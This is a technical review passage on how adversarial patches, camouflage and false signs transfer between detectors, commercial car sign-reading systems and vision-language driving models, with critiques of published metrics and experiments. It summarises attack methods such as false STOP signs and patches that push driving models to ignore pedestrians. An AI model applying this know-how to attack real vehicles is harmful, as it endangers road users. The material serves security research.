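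There is little evidence on transformers. RT-DETR, DETR, Deformable DETR and ViTDet differ considerably, and most of what is known about each as a surrogate or target comes from one or two studies. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested patches designed for convolutional detectors on transformer classifiers and found success rates from 40% to almost 100%. It leaves a comparison with random noise to future work, so those rates include the effect that any patch of that size would have had. They are also weak evidence about detectors, which are harder to fool than classifiers.

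The choice of photographs also leaves a gap in the evidence, even for the well-measured YOLO pairs. Many studies optimise patches on INRIA Person, a dataset of low-resolution images. According to Cao and colleagues, patches from such datasets usually perform poorly on high-resolution driving scenes.

Physical results for individual pairs of surrogate and target come mainly from Wu and colleagues, Braunegg and colleagues, and Kotuliak and colleagues, who all used detectors from 2019 or earlier. The large transfer matrices for newer detectors come from digital tests. Printing a few dozen of Bayer and colleagues' patches along with grey controls and photographing them once would be enough to connect the physical and digital results, because the same photographs could then be run through all 28 detectors.

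## Road tests against commercial traffic-sign systems

Many new cars read road signs with a camera and show the result on the dashboard. An outside experimenter usually sees only this display, not the detector's output. Two early studies reported high success rates for printed signs in road tests, but only one used a commercial system. The largest test since then, on four cars, found that attacks meant to hide a sign nearly always failed. Differences between models probably explain part of the failure. Another reason is that a car has many chances to detect a sign and needs to detect it only once.

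### Two early claims

In *DARTS* (2018), Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues mounted a GoPro camera behind a windscreen and drove towards printed signs at about 16 km/h. They had optimised the signs to make one neural network read them as a traffic sign of the attacker's choice, and they ran the videos through both that network and a second one. Both were research classifiers trained on the same sign photographs. The table shows how often the signs fooled the second network.

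| Pattern made from | Digital test | Drive-by test |
|---|---|---|
| A real traffic sign | 7% | 97% |
| A well-known logo | 14% | 33% |
| A blank coloured sign | 3% | 98% |

The printed patterns transferred ten times better than the digital ones, largely because of selection. The digital figures cover every pattern the group generated. For the road tests, the group printed two patterns of each type that had done well in simulation, and for the second network it reported only the better one. The drive-by rate also excludes video frames in which the system failed to detect a sign. An attacker with hundreds of candidates can evidently find one that transfers, even though a typical candidate does not.

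Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues extended this method to a commercial system in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019). They altered speed-limit signs so that the car would report a different limit. To avoid printing hundreds of signs that might not work, they showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them from various angles and distances, and ran the photographs through a classifier not used in the optimisation. About 100 candidates fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it read the unaltered sign correctly. The group chose by hand which of these to print, placed the printed signs among unaltered ones around a test track in the Negev desert, and drove past at 30 to 70 km/h while recording the car's output.

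Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that did worked on almost every lap. The printed signs came from the hundred candidates, out of 1,500, that had passed screening. If they were typical of that hundred, and if none of the rejected candidates would have worked, then about 40 of the original 1,500 could fool the car, or just under 3%. Before the experiment, Morgulis and colleagues had guessed that fewer than 5% would transfer.

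The researchers counted a wrong speed limit as a success, along with an unexpected reaction in which the sign-reading system froze for about a minute. They counted it as a failure if the car showed nothing, because ignoring an altered sign is a reasonable response. The 40% success rate comes from a single car, and it is weak evidence about hiding attacks, where the attacker wants the car to show nothing.

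### Thirty combinations on four cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested whether published hiding attacks work on commercial cars in general. It used the three attacks that had already shown physical transfer to black-box models: RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues), SIB (*Seeing Isn't Believing*, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) and FTE (*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia and colleagues, 2022). Wang and colleagues reproduced each attack on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.

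Wang and colleagues tested attacks on STOP signs and speed-limit signs against four vehicle models from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the United States. They tested 30 of the 48 possible combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign type, presumably because not every car reads both types of sign, and ran each one three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign correctly.

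Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked. The three attacks averaged a 51.6% success rate on unseen models in the papers that introduced them. Both successes hid STOP signs from the same car, labelled C2. One attack worked on that car only when optimised on Faster R-CNN, and a different attack only when optimised on YOLOv5. An attacker could therefore not have known in advance which surrogate model to use, and the car's display is the only feedback.

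Both successful attacks hid the sign in all three runs. Wang and colleagues conclude that some commercial systems are much more vulnerable to transferred attacks than research models are, even though the attacks do not generalise across cars or sign types. They draw the same conclusion about an earlier report that FTE had succeeded against a commercial system. That result was probably real for the system tested, but it gave little reason to expect success on another one.

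### A sign seen once stays on the display

Wang and colleagues investigated why commercial systems did so much better than research models, and found that many of the cars keep signs in memory after detecting them. When they showed a car a STOP sign for one second and then hid it, the car was still displaying the sign 60 seconds later. These systems store a sign's type and location until they have finished reacting to it, for example by passing it. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation.

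Remembering detected signs helps protect a car against attacks that hide signs, but makes it more vulnerable to attacks that create false ones. To hide a sign, a pattern has to prevent detection throughout the approach, because the car will remember the sign after a single detection, even if the pattern works from then on. To create a false sign, a pattern has to fool the car only once, because the car will then remember a sign that does not exist.

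A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose there are n moments during the approach at which the car could detect a sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. The probabilities of success for the whole approach are

$$P_{\text{hide}}=p^{\,n},\qquad P_{\text{false sign}}=1-(1-p)^{n}$$

With ten moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds on only 35% of approaches, while a false sign that works 10% of the time at each moment succeeds on 65%. At the same success rate per moment, hiding a sign is never easier than creating a false one, and the two are equally hard only when there is a single moment or when the rate is 0% or 100%.

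Two images taken a fraction of a second apart look much alike, so an attack that works on one will usually work on the next, and the moments are not independent. If the outcome were the same throughout an approach, the hiding attack would succeed on 90% of approaches, the same rate as at each moment. The true rate is probably between 35% and 90%, depending on how much the view changes as the car gets closer. A hiding attack can also fail consistently at one distance, such as close range, where the sign fills more of the image. It then fails on every approach, however well it works at other distances.

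### Success on a frame and success on a drive

Most studies of traffic-sign attacks report the share of video frames or photographs in which the attack works. This model-level success rate describes what one detector does with one image. System-level success depends on what the car finally displays or does, which is all that affects the driver. In an example from the slides that accompany the paper, a car's approach consists of two equal stretches, and an attack fails in every frame of one and works in every frame of the other. The model-level success rate is 50%, but the share of approaches on which the attack succeeds is 0% if it hides a sign and 100% if it creates a false one.

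Wang and colleagues propose two metrics that estimate system-level success from measurements on a model. They start from the time t that a car needs to see a sign before it remembers it. At speed v the car covers a distance vt in that time, so an approach of length d contains about m = d/(vt) stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise the sign. The success rate in each stretch can differ, because it comes from measurements at that distance. Let h_j be the rate at which the attack hides the sign in stretch j, and a_j the rate at which it produces a false sign there. The metrics, called SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for attacks that make a sign appear, then amount to

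$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{j=1}^{m}h_j,\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-a_j)$$

These are the same formulas as before with a separate rate for each stretch, and they share the assumption that the stretches are independent.

Wang and colleagues applied SysHA to white-box results. The table compares the usual model-level rate with the system-level estimate.

| Attack | Model-level, white-box | SysHA, white-box |
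|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The attacks in this table were not transferred between models, so none of the decrease comes from differences between models. Even an attacker with the exact parameters of the car's detector would be expected to fail on more than nine in ten approaches with RP2 or FTE. SIB keeps about half of its success because its initial rate was high.

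Which attacks look promising also depends on the metric. Wang and colleagues found that a design change could raise an attack's model-level success rate by more than 20% but its system-level rate by only 1%. The simple formula shows why. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the chance of hiding the sign over ten moments only from 0.1% to 3%. They also found that hiding a sign can appear easier than creating a false one when measured frame by frame, yet be much harder over a whole drive, even when both attacks come from the same paper. A method that improves transfer between detectors by a few points may therefore make no difference to whether a car displays the sign.

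### Model mismatch or system design

The cars' resistance could come from differences between the surrogate and the car's own model, or from the requirement to hide the sign throughout the approach. The published figures allow a rough estimate of each effect. Averaged over the three attacks, white-box success is 64% at model level and 19% under SysHA, which suggests that the requirement cuts success by a factor of a little over three. On the cars, transferred attacks succeeded in 7% of combinations, a further drop by a factor of a little under three. This second drop includes the effect of model mismatch, but also of differences in cameras, image processing and the quality of the reproduced attacks.

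Two successes in 30 combinations allow only a rough estimate. A third would have raised the rate on the cars to 10% and reduced the second factor to about two. Wang and colleagues report that the system-level success of transferred hiding attacks can be as low as about 13% by their metric. At that rate, about four of the 30 combinations would have worked, which is hard to distinguish from two. So the cars' models may not be unusually hard to transfer to, and research models might have shown a similar success rate under the same scoring.

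Comparing the cars, however, suggests that the detector, or some other part of the system, mattered more than spatial memorisation in resisting the attacks. C1 resisted every attack even though it showed no memorisation in the test, while C2, which did memorise signs, was the only car that the attacks fooled.

The evidence from C1 is weaker than it looks, however, because Wang and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the car displayed the sign correctly at any point. An attack on C1 therefore also had to work at every moment, even though C1 would have forgotten an early detection. If a pattern hid the sign from C1 for most of the approach and the display showed it only briefly, the driver might well miss it, but the experiment would record the same failure as if the pattern had no effect. C1's resistance shows that a car can pass this test without memory, but it does not show that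 the attacks failed to transfer to C1's detector.

C2 is more informative about transfer. Because it stores detected signs in memory, an attack can keep a sign off the display only by working on the detector at practically every moment when the sign could be stored. Two patterns optimised on other models still kept the sign off the display in every run. Strong transfer to a commercial detector is therefore possible, but the other patterns failed on C2, and success on C2 gave a pattern no advantage on the other cars.

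An experimenter could separate the two explanations by using the one-second exposures from the memorisation test. They would briefly show the attacked sign to a stationary car, record whether the display reacts, clear the memory and repeat the test at the next distance. This would give a success rate at each distance, as tests on research detectors do. If the rates were high on cars where the attacks had failed during driving, system design would be the main reason for those failures. Rates near zero would mean that the patterns did not transfer. The experimenter would also need to show unaltered signs in the same way as a control, since a car may fail to read any sign that appears so briefly.

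### Limits of the four-car test

Wang and colleagues reproduced the attacks themselves, so some failures could come from the reproduction rather than the original method. Each combination had only three runs. At 95% confidence, three failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%. The overall finding is more certain than the result for any single combination, because 28 combinations failed and a high average success rate would have produced more than two successes.

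The cars also drove at only 5 mph, which probably made hiding harder, because under the paper's formula a slower car has more chances to memorise the sign. If a car can see a sign from 30 metres and needs half a second to memorise it, the approach contains about 27 half-second periods at 5 mph and only four or five at 30 mph. A hiding attack that must succeed in every period, with a 90% chance in each, would work on 6% of approaches at the lower speed and about 60% at the higher one. The 30 metres and half a second are invented for the example, and faster driving also brings motion blur, which could weaken the pattern. Still, a low success rate at 5 mph does not guarantee a low rate in normal traffic.

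Readers also cannot tell which four cars were tested, because the slides list five vehicle models to protect the manufacturers. The detectors' architectures and training data are unknown too, so readers cannot check whether C2's detector resembles either surrogate more than the other cars' detectors do. Such a resemblance would be a natural explanation for the two successes, although it would have to account for why each attack needed a different surrogate.

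### A later test with false signs

Attacks that create a false sign have succeeded far more often on commercial cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a 97% success rate on the commercial systems of two leading car brands, across two types of sign and different sign positions. Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen worked on both this study and the four-car study.

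Their method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to draw something like a roadside logo or graffiti, and adjusts the picture until a surrogate model, YOLOv5, detects it as a STOP sign or a speed limit. In outdoor tests with 60-centimetre posters and a camera, six other research detectors also detected the false STOP sign as real, in 64% to 100% of frames. They attribute the poor transfer of older attacks to pixel-by-pixel optimisation. In a digital comparison, SIB's false STOP sign worked on its own surrogate, YOLOv3, in 98.6% of cases, but on seven other detectors in an average of 5%. Those detectors have no memory, so differences between models alone can make an attack like SIB fail.

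Some of DiffSign's success could come from its pictures simply looking like signs. NDD, an older attack, gave the generator the same description but did not optimise the picture against the detector in the same way. Without the word "STOP" on it, the NDD picture fooled the eight detectors in 15% of cases on average, compared with 83% for DiffSign. Resemblance therefore explains a modest part of the effect on research detectors, although NDD's success rate reached 44% on Mask R-CNN. NDD pictures would also be a good control in tests on a commercial car.

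Creating a false sign is easier than hiding a real one, so the 97% also does not mean that DiffSign transfers better to commercial cars than the hiding attacks did. At night, the false STOP sign fooled YOLOv5 in only 48% of frames, but Ma and colleagues argue that with spatial memorisation this is enough for complete success at system level. The simple formula gives a similar result. With ten independent moments per approach, a 48% success rate at each would create a false sign on more than 99% of approaches but hide a real one on less than 0.1%. By the same calculation, a false-sign attack needs to succeed at only about 30% of moments to reach 97% overall, while a hiding attack that succeeded at 76% of moments would hide the sign on fewer than 7% of approaches.

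## Transfer between 3D detectors and between vision-language driving models

3D detectors estimate how far away other vehicles are, which a car needs to know for braking and can't get from a box drawn on an image. Vision-language driving models, which are newer and still experimental, describe the scene in words and recommend an action. In published tests, a camouflage that makes one 3D detector misjudge a car's position has almost no effect on another, while patches made for one vision-language model reportedly keep 73% to 91% of their success on others. But the experiments also differ in the attacker's goal, the optimisation and the measure of success, so the difference in transfer does not by itself show that vision-language models share more weaknesses.

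### From images to positions in metres

Camera-based 3D detectors start with a neural network that turns each image into a grid of features. Xie, Li and colleagues sort these detectors into three groups by how they get from features to 3D boxes (*On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, 2023). Monocular detectors such as FCOS3D predict the boxes directly from a single image. Detectors such as BEVDet and BEVDepth take images from several cameras, estimate a depth for every pixel and use it to place the image features at points in space. They collect these features on a bird's-eye-view map, a grid of the surroundings seen from above, and use the map to predict boxes, each with a centre and size in metres, a heading and a speed. Detectors such as PETR and BEVFormer skip the depth estimate and use learned queries to gather the relevant features from the images.

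In detectors that estimate depth, a small depth error can shift an object's predicted position considerably. If the estimate for a car 20 metres away is 5% too high, the detector places the car a metre too far back, even though its outline in the image has not changed.

### A camouflage that shifts a car's position

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, designed a camouflage that makes a vehicle seem to drift into the path of a passing car, so that the passing car brakes for no reason. The texture never changes, but the passing car sees it from a changing angle, and the error is meant to grow from one frame to the next. For three consecutive frames k, the shift is

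$$d_k=(\hat{c}_k-c_k)^{\top}\bar{u}$$

where c_k is the centre of the detected box without camouflage, ĉ_k is the centre with it, and ū is the direction in which the attacker wants the box to move. The optimisation looks for the texture δ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{k=1}^{3}d_k-\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{2}\big(d_{k+1}-d_k-\bar{s}\big)^2$$

The second sum penalises any step between frames that differs from the intended step s̄. Another term penalises changes to the box's confidence, size and heading, because the detector must still output a normal vehicle, only in the wrong place.

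Ju and colleagues rendered the camouflage onto vehicles in photographs from nuScenes, a public dataset of street recordings. They attacked three bird's-eye-view detectors and tested each camouflage on all three. The table gives the average shift in the third frame, in metres.

| Camouflage optimised on | BEVDet | BEVDepth | FastBEV++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| BEVDepth | −0.09 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
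| FastBEV++ | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

The white-box shifts are between 0.43 and 0.68 m, and the best transferred shift is 0.13 m. In one case the box moved slightly the wrong way. The table has no row for an unoptimised texture, so any unusual paint might cause shifts of about 0.1 m.

The white-box camouflage made simulated planning software brake hard in 55% to 62% of test scenes on average. The highest rate, 87.5%, is seven out of eight scenes with vans, and the optimisation used those same scenes. The transfer experiments measured only box shifts, not braking, but another experiment gives an idea of how much braking to expect. When Ju and colleagues removed the term that pushes the box sideways, the white-box shift on BEVDet fell to 0.12 m, and hard braking fell from about 60% of scenes to about 20%.

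The third frame may understate the effect for one pair. With the BEVDepth camouflage, FastBEV++ misplaced the car by 0.14 m opposite to the intended direction in the first frame and by 0.13 m in the intended direction in the third. The predicted box therefore moved 0.27 m between those frames, compared with 0.36 m for the camouflage optimised on FastBEV++. Tracking software infers motion from such changes, so the BEVDepth camouflage might cause more braking than expected from the final position alone. For the other five pairs, the box moved 0.10 m or less.

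Transfer to other vehicle types worked much better. A camouflage optimised on SUVs shifted sedans by 0.34 m, and one optimised on sedans shifted SUVs by 0.35 m, about two thirds of the shift on the original type. The detector stayed the same in this test, so the texture's effect evidently depends much more on the detector than on the shape of the car.

Ju and colleagues think the attack transfers badly because each detector builds the map, combines features and calculates boxes in its own way, but they did not test this. According to Xie and colleagues, the designs of BEVDet and BEVDepth differ only in how they estimate depth, yet the two detectors have the two lowest values in the table. The camouflage may exploit the depth estimate. But the two detectors also have separately trained weights, and Wu and colleagues' YOLOv3 patch lost more than half of its effect on a retrained copy of the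 same detector. Testing the camouflage on a second BEVDet, trained from scratch, would show how much of the loss comes from the weights.

### Less precise attacks on 3D detectors

Xie and colleagues had earlier tested transfer with a coarser goal. They optimised patches to make a detector label cars as pedestrians and everything else as cars, and pasted them digitally onto the centre of each object. They measured the drop in mAP relative to a random patch of the same size. The FCOS3D patch lowered PETR's mAP by more than 70%, although FCOS3D is a monocular detector and PETR is not. Patches from BEVDet and BEVDepth transferred poorly even with this goal. So attacks can transfer between 3D detectors, and transfer in Ju and colleagues' table is probably low partly because they used two poor surrogates.

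A precise goal is harder to reach even in white-box attacks. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, optimised posters that lie flat on the road and make a detector report a vehicle that is not there. An attack succeeds if the detector places a vehicle within a set distance of the poster's centre. The table shows success rates in digital tests on one version of BEVDet.

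| Distance allowed | Optimised poster | Photograph of a vehicle | Random poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 62.6% | 30.4% | 8.0% |
| 1.5 m | 55.6% | 22.8% | 4.9% |
| 1.0 m | 42.7% | 15.7% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 m | 23.3% | 6.3% | 0.8% |

Every row uses the same posters and detector, so the stricter criterion alone removes almost two thirds of the successes. The photographs succeeded in 45% of cases at 2 metres on a version of BEVDet4D, which also uses earlier frames, compared with 49% for the optimised posters. An attacker with a coarse goal may therefore achieve it on many models with a picture that was not optimised on any of them.

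### From images to driving decisions

A vision-language driving model receives camera images and a written instruction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, write the whole process as

$$y=f_p\big(f_l(f_v(x^{v}),\,f_t(x^{t}))\big)$$

The vision encoder f_v turns the images x^v into feature vectors, and f_t splits the instruction x^t into tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. The language model f_l combines the two and produces output tokens. The last step, f_p, turns these into either a written answer or points for the car to drive through. Software then calculates steering, throttle and braking from those points. Developers often take the vision encoder from a model already trained on a large image collection. A common choice is CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions.

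Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) measured transfer between three vision-language driving models (Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD) in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They describe their patches as physical, but ran all their tests in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scene, the car approaches a pedestrian on a crosswalk, and the attacker uses a patch on a bus shelter to try to make the model recommend driving on. In the other, the car is on a highway, and the attacker uses a patch on a billboard to try to make the car turn right into a concrete barrier.

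They optimised each patch without gradients, using natural evolution strategies. At each step the method adds small random changes to the patch, queries the model with each version, and moves the patch towards the versions that worked better. The loss compares the model's answer with a target sentence, such as "The driver should accelerate and continue forward because the road is clear." CLIP's text encoder turns both into vectors, and the loss falls as the angle between them gets smaller.

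### What a transfer rate of 0.73 to 0.91 means

The success rate is the share of video frames in which the model recommends the unsafe action. If ASR_ij is the success rate on model j of a patch optimised on model i, the transfer rate is

$$T_{ij}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{ij}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{ii}}$$

A rate of 1 means the patch works as well on the target as on its own surrogate. In the crosswalk scene, the patches succeeded on their own surrogates in 76.0% of frames for Dolphins, 84.4% for OmniDrive and 71.7% for LeapVAD.

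| Patch optimised on | Tested on | Success rate | Published transfer rate | Rate by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | OmniDrive | 58.3% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Dolphins | LeapVAD | 62.1% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| OmniDrive | Dolphins | 61.7% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| OmniDrive | LeapVAD | 68.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| LeapVAD | Dolphins | 65.2% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| LeapVAD | OmniDrive | 72.1% | 0.85 | 1.01 |

The published rate in the last row does not follow the formula. It matches 72.1 divided by 84.4, where 84.4 is the success rate of OmniDrive's own patch. The highway results contain the same error. By the formula, the LeapVAD patch lost no effectiveness when transferred to OmniDrive, and the crosswalk rates range from 0.73 to 1.01.

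Dividing by the surrogate's own success rate also affects the rankings. Fernandez and colleagues call Dolphins the model most vulnerable to transferred patches because it has the highest average incoming transfer rate (0.82). Yet transferred patches succeeded less often on Dolphins (63% on average) than on the other two models (65% each). None of these differences means much, because each success rate comes from five simulated drives of 8 to 12 frames. Even if the frames were independent, a 65% rate from 50 frames would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

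The experiment also lacks a control patch, such as an ordinary advertisement or random noise in the same place. Fernandez and colleagues compared the attacks only with drives without any patch. The missing noise control matters especially because the optimisation starts from random noise and tries only about 3,000 random directions in a space of 786,000 pixel values, so the finished patch may still be mostly the original noise. If noise on a bus shelter were enough to confuse these models, the patches would appear to transfer very well.

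Fernandez and colleagues believe that shared vision encoders are the main reason for the transfer, and they group Dolphins and LeapVAD together as models based on CLIP. But they list a different encoder for each model: CLIP ViT-L/14 for Dolphins, EVA-02-L for OmniDrive, and Qwen-VL-7B for LeapVAD, which is itself a complete vision-language model. Related pretraining could still give these encoders similar weaknesses, but the success rates do not match the proposed grouping. In both scenes, the patches made for LeapVAD and OmniDrive each worked better on the other model than on Dolphins.

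### A second comparison of the same models

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, attacked the same three models in the same two scenes. Without a patch, the models recommended an unsafe action in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames. Nearly all of the unsafe recommendations in the attacked drives are therefore due to the presence of some patch, but this comparison also lacks a control patch.

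Its success rates also show how much the results vary between experiments. In the crosswalk scene, the attack on OmniDrive succeeded in 71.8% of frames, compared with 84.4% in the transfer study, although the optimisation settings were the same. That 13-point difference is as large as the average loss when a patch was moved to another model. It is also unclear whether each model had its own patch, because the description of the optimisation mentions only queries to Dolphins. If all three models were tested with the Dolphins patch, two of the three results measure transfer and show almost no loss in success rate.

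The patches often made the models leave the pedestrian out of their descriptions. Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian in 92% of frames without the patch and 21% with it. With the patch, LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian in 48% of frames and recommended the unsafe action in 68%, so it did both in at least 16%.

### Camouflage on Dolphins and patches on robot vehicles

Random patterns may have little effect on these models. In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025) covered simulated vehicles with a texture optimised to change the features inside Dolphins as much as possible. Its success rate averaged 54% across questions about perception, prediction and planning. A random texture changed the wording of the answers but had a 0% success rate. This makes it less likely that Fernandez and colleagues' patches worked only as a distraction,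 although a random texture on a car differs from noise on a billboard. In the abstract, Kong and colleagues describe their texture as general across architectures, but they report results for Dolphins and concede in the conclusion that the attack mainly works white-box.

Wang and colleagues used CLIP, rather than a driving model, as the surrogate for their black-box attack. They optimised changes to the image to bring its features closer to those of a misleading description, such as one that leads to a planning error. Their digital attack adds faint noise to the whole image, which nobody could print and place on a road. It lowered Dolphins' score on a set of driving questions from 44.9 to 34.7, and the score of GPT-4o, a general commercial model, from 47.6 to 33.9. Noise optimised on another driving model, DriveLM, with a standard gradient method lowered Dolphins' score only to 41.5.

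Wang and colleagues also ran the only test on real vehicles in this group of studies. Dolphins steered two small robots around an indoor track, with a second language model translating its commands into wheel speeds and steering angles. They used CLIP to optimise patches on photographs of the track, then printed the patches and stuck them on a stop sign and on a vehicle blocking the way. The robots completed 13 of 18 runs without patches and 2 of 18 with them. The difference is too large to be chance, but there was no control patch, so some of the failures could have come from covering part of the sign. Dolphins' own vision encoder is also a version of CLIP, so the surrogate and the target shared a major component.

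### Why the two groups of results differ

The gap remains when the results are in the same units. The shifts in Ju and colleagues' table, converted to transfer rates with the formula above, range from −0.21 to 0.30 and average 0.10, far below the rates for the vision-language models.

A weakened attack always produces a smaller shift in metres, but it can still change a recommendation if it pushes the model past some threshold. Suppose a patch pushes its surrogate with a strength of 10 and the target with a strength of 5, and both models change their recommendation at 4. The patch loses half its strength on the target but succeeds on both models, so the transfer rate is 1. Fernandez and colleagues could check for this by publishing how close each answer came to the target sentence, which their loss function already measures.

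The precision of the attack's goal probably also matters a great deal. Ju and colleagues' camouflage has to move a box in one direction without changing its size, heading or confidence. If another detector moves the box backwards, changes its size or misses the car, the attack counts as a failure even though the output is wrong. The attacks on vision-language models also had a specific goal, but many different answers count as a recommendation to drive on. Precision cannot be the whole explanation, because Xie and colleagues found that patches from BEVDet and BEVDepth transferred poorly even with a coarse goal. Ju and colleagues could measure the effect of precision without optimising anything new, by counting every missed car, wrong label or displaced box in their existing outputs.

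Shared components only partly explain transfer. BEVDet and BEVDepth have nearly the same design, yet attacks did not transfer usefully between them. Attacks did transfer well between the three vision-language models, even though their listed encoders differ. In Wang and colleagues' digital tests on Dolphins, replacing CLIP as the surrogate with BLIP, another model that links images and text, gave almost the same score (34.7 in both cases), so the attack did not need a surrogate from the encoder family that Dolphins uses. The choice of surrogate still matters, because two others of this kind did clearly worse, at 39.9 and 41.5.

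These studies do not isolate the effect of the optimisation method. Ju and colleagues used exact gradients for 3,000 steps, which lets a texture exploit fine details of one detector. Random search is too crude for that and may find only broad patterns that affect many models. It may also produce a weaker attack on the surrogate, which raises the transfer rate by shrinking its denominator. Kong and colleagues report that their gradient-based camouflage works mainly on its own surrogate, which fits this explanation, but Wang and colleagues' gradient-based attack did transfer. No study here tried both methods with the same goal on the same models. Fernandez and colleagues' setup would suit such a test, because all three models are open and an attacker could compute gradients for at least the vision encoders.

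## Why an attack can fit only its own surrogate

When an attacker optimises a pattern on a surrogate, the optimisation uses anything that works on that model. Part of the resulting pattern may exploit weaknesses that other models share, while the rest exploits details of the surrogate alone. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the size and origin of the surrogate-specific part, and have tested them with digital attacks, mostly on image classifiers. Evidence from printed patterns is limited to a few comparisons between detectors.

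### One step along the surrogate's gradient

The simplest account considers a single small change to an image. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, start from the target's loss ℓ_t, which is high when the target gets the image x wrong. The attacker wants to raise it. (The loss in the formula for p* falls as the attack improves, so the signs there are reversed.) The gradient g_t gives the rate at which ℓ_t rises with each pixel value. For a small change δ,

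$$\ell_t(x+\delta)\approx \ell_t(x)+\delta^{\top}g_t$$

Suppose the attacker can change the image by a total length of ε but knows only the surrogate's gradient, g_s. The best available choice is a step of length ε in the direction of g_s, which changes the target's loss by

$$\Delta\ell_t\approx\varepsilon\,\frac{g_s^{\top}g_t}{\lVert g_s\rVert}=\varepsilon\,\lVert g_t\rVert\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would step along g_t and raise the loss by ε‖g_t‖. The transferred step therefore has cos θ times the effect of the white-box step, and this cosine is the gradient similarity of the two models.

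If the cosine between the two models' gradients is 0.1, the gradients are 84 degrees apart and a tenth of the attack's effect transfers. Suppose a white-box step raises the target's loss by 5, and the target makes a mistake once its loss has risen by 2. A step transferred from the surrogate raises the loss by only 0.5, so an experimenter who counts mistakes sees the attack succeed completely on the surrogate and fail completely on the target. A step four times as long would raise the loss by 2 and fool the target. Printed patterns can use these longer steps because they aren't expected to be invisible.

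A cosine of 0.1 is also far above chance. Two random directions in a space with n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has about 150,000 values, that is about 0.003. Two models with a cosine of 0.1 therefore have a good deal in common.

The ratio equals the cosine only if the attacker's limit is on the total length of the change. If the limit is on each pixel, the best step depends on the signs of the gradient, and a similar measure of alignment replaces the cosine. A patch attacker can change only the pixels under the patch, so agreement between the models elsewhere in the image doesn't help.

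### Large patterns and many images

The straight-line approximation holds for small changes, or for models whose loss is nearly linear. A printed patch completely replaces the pixels it covers, and the optimisation recomputes the gradient at every step. The cosine between the models' gradients on the clean image therefore applies only to the first of perhaps thousands of steps.

Some detector results contradict the linear account, which implies that a transferred patch cannot outperform one optimised on the target model, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. For example, Wu and colleagues' YOLOv2 patch lowered the AP of R50-C4 more than the patch optimised on R50-C4 did. The white-box optimisation must have stopped before finding the best available pattern.

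Averaging over many photographs can also make two models' gradients more similar, because the gradient for a patch is the average of its gradients on all the images. Suppose each model's gradient on an image is the sum of a part that both models share on every image, with squared length 1, and a model-specific part with squared length 49. The cosine on a single image is then 1/50, or 0.02. If the model-specific part varies at random from image to image, it mostly cancels out over 1,000 images, and the cosine of the averages rises to 0.95. But if 9 of the 49 units come from a model-specific component that is the same on every image, averaging cannot remove it, and the cosine rises only to 0.1. Gradient similarity measured on individual photographs can therefore be a poor predictor of how well a patch optimised on thousands of them will transfer.

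### Alignment, sensitivity and stability

The formula contains two of the factors that Demontis and colleagues identify, the alignment of the gradients and the size of the target's gradient. A large ‖g_t‖ means that the target's loss reacts strongly to small changes, so the target is easier to fool from any surrogate. They add a third factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss:

$$V=\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\ell_s^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\ell_s\big]^2$$

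The average is over surrogates trained on different samples D of the same kind of data. If V is large, the loss has peaks that appear only with some training samples. An optimiser may climb one of these peaks and find a change that works only on that surrogate.

They tested all three factors on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s and classifiers that detect Android malware. The models ranged from linear classifiers to small neural networks, each trained with strong and weak regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple. Surrogates and targets were trained on separate data. The ratio of transferred to white-box error was higher when the surrogate's and target's gradients were better aligned. For each type of model, the strongly regularised version was less vulnerable as a target. It was also a better surrogate on average, and nearly as good when trained on a fifth of the data.

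Gradient size is harder to compare between types of model. One logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, have no usable gradient, yet small changes computed on other models fooled them on the digit images. One tree decided between 8 and 9 by whether a pixel exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much more robust on the malware data, where the attack could change only a few features.

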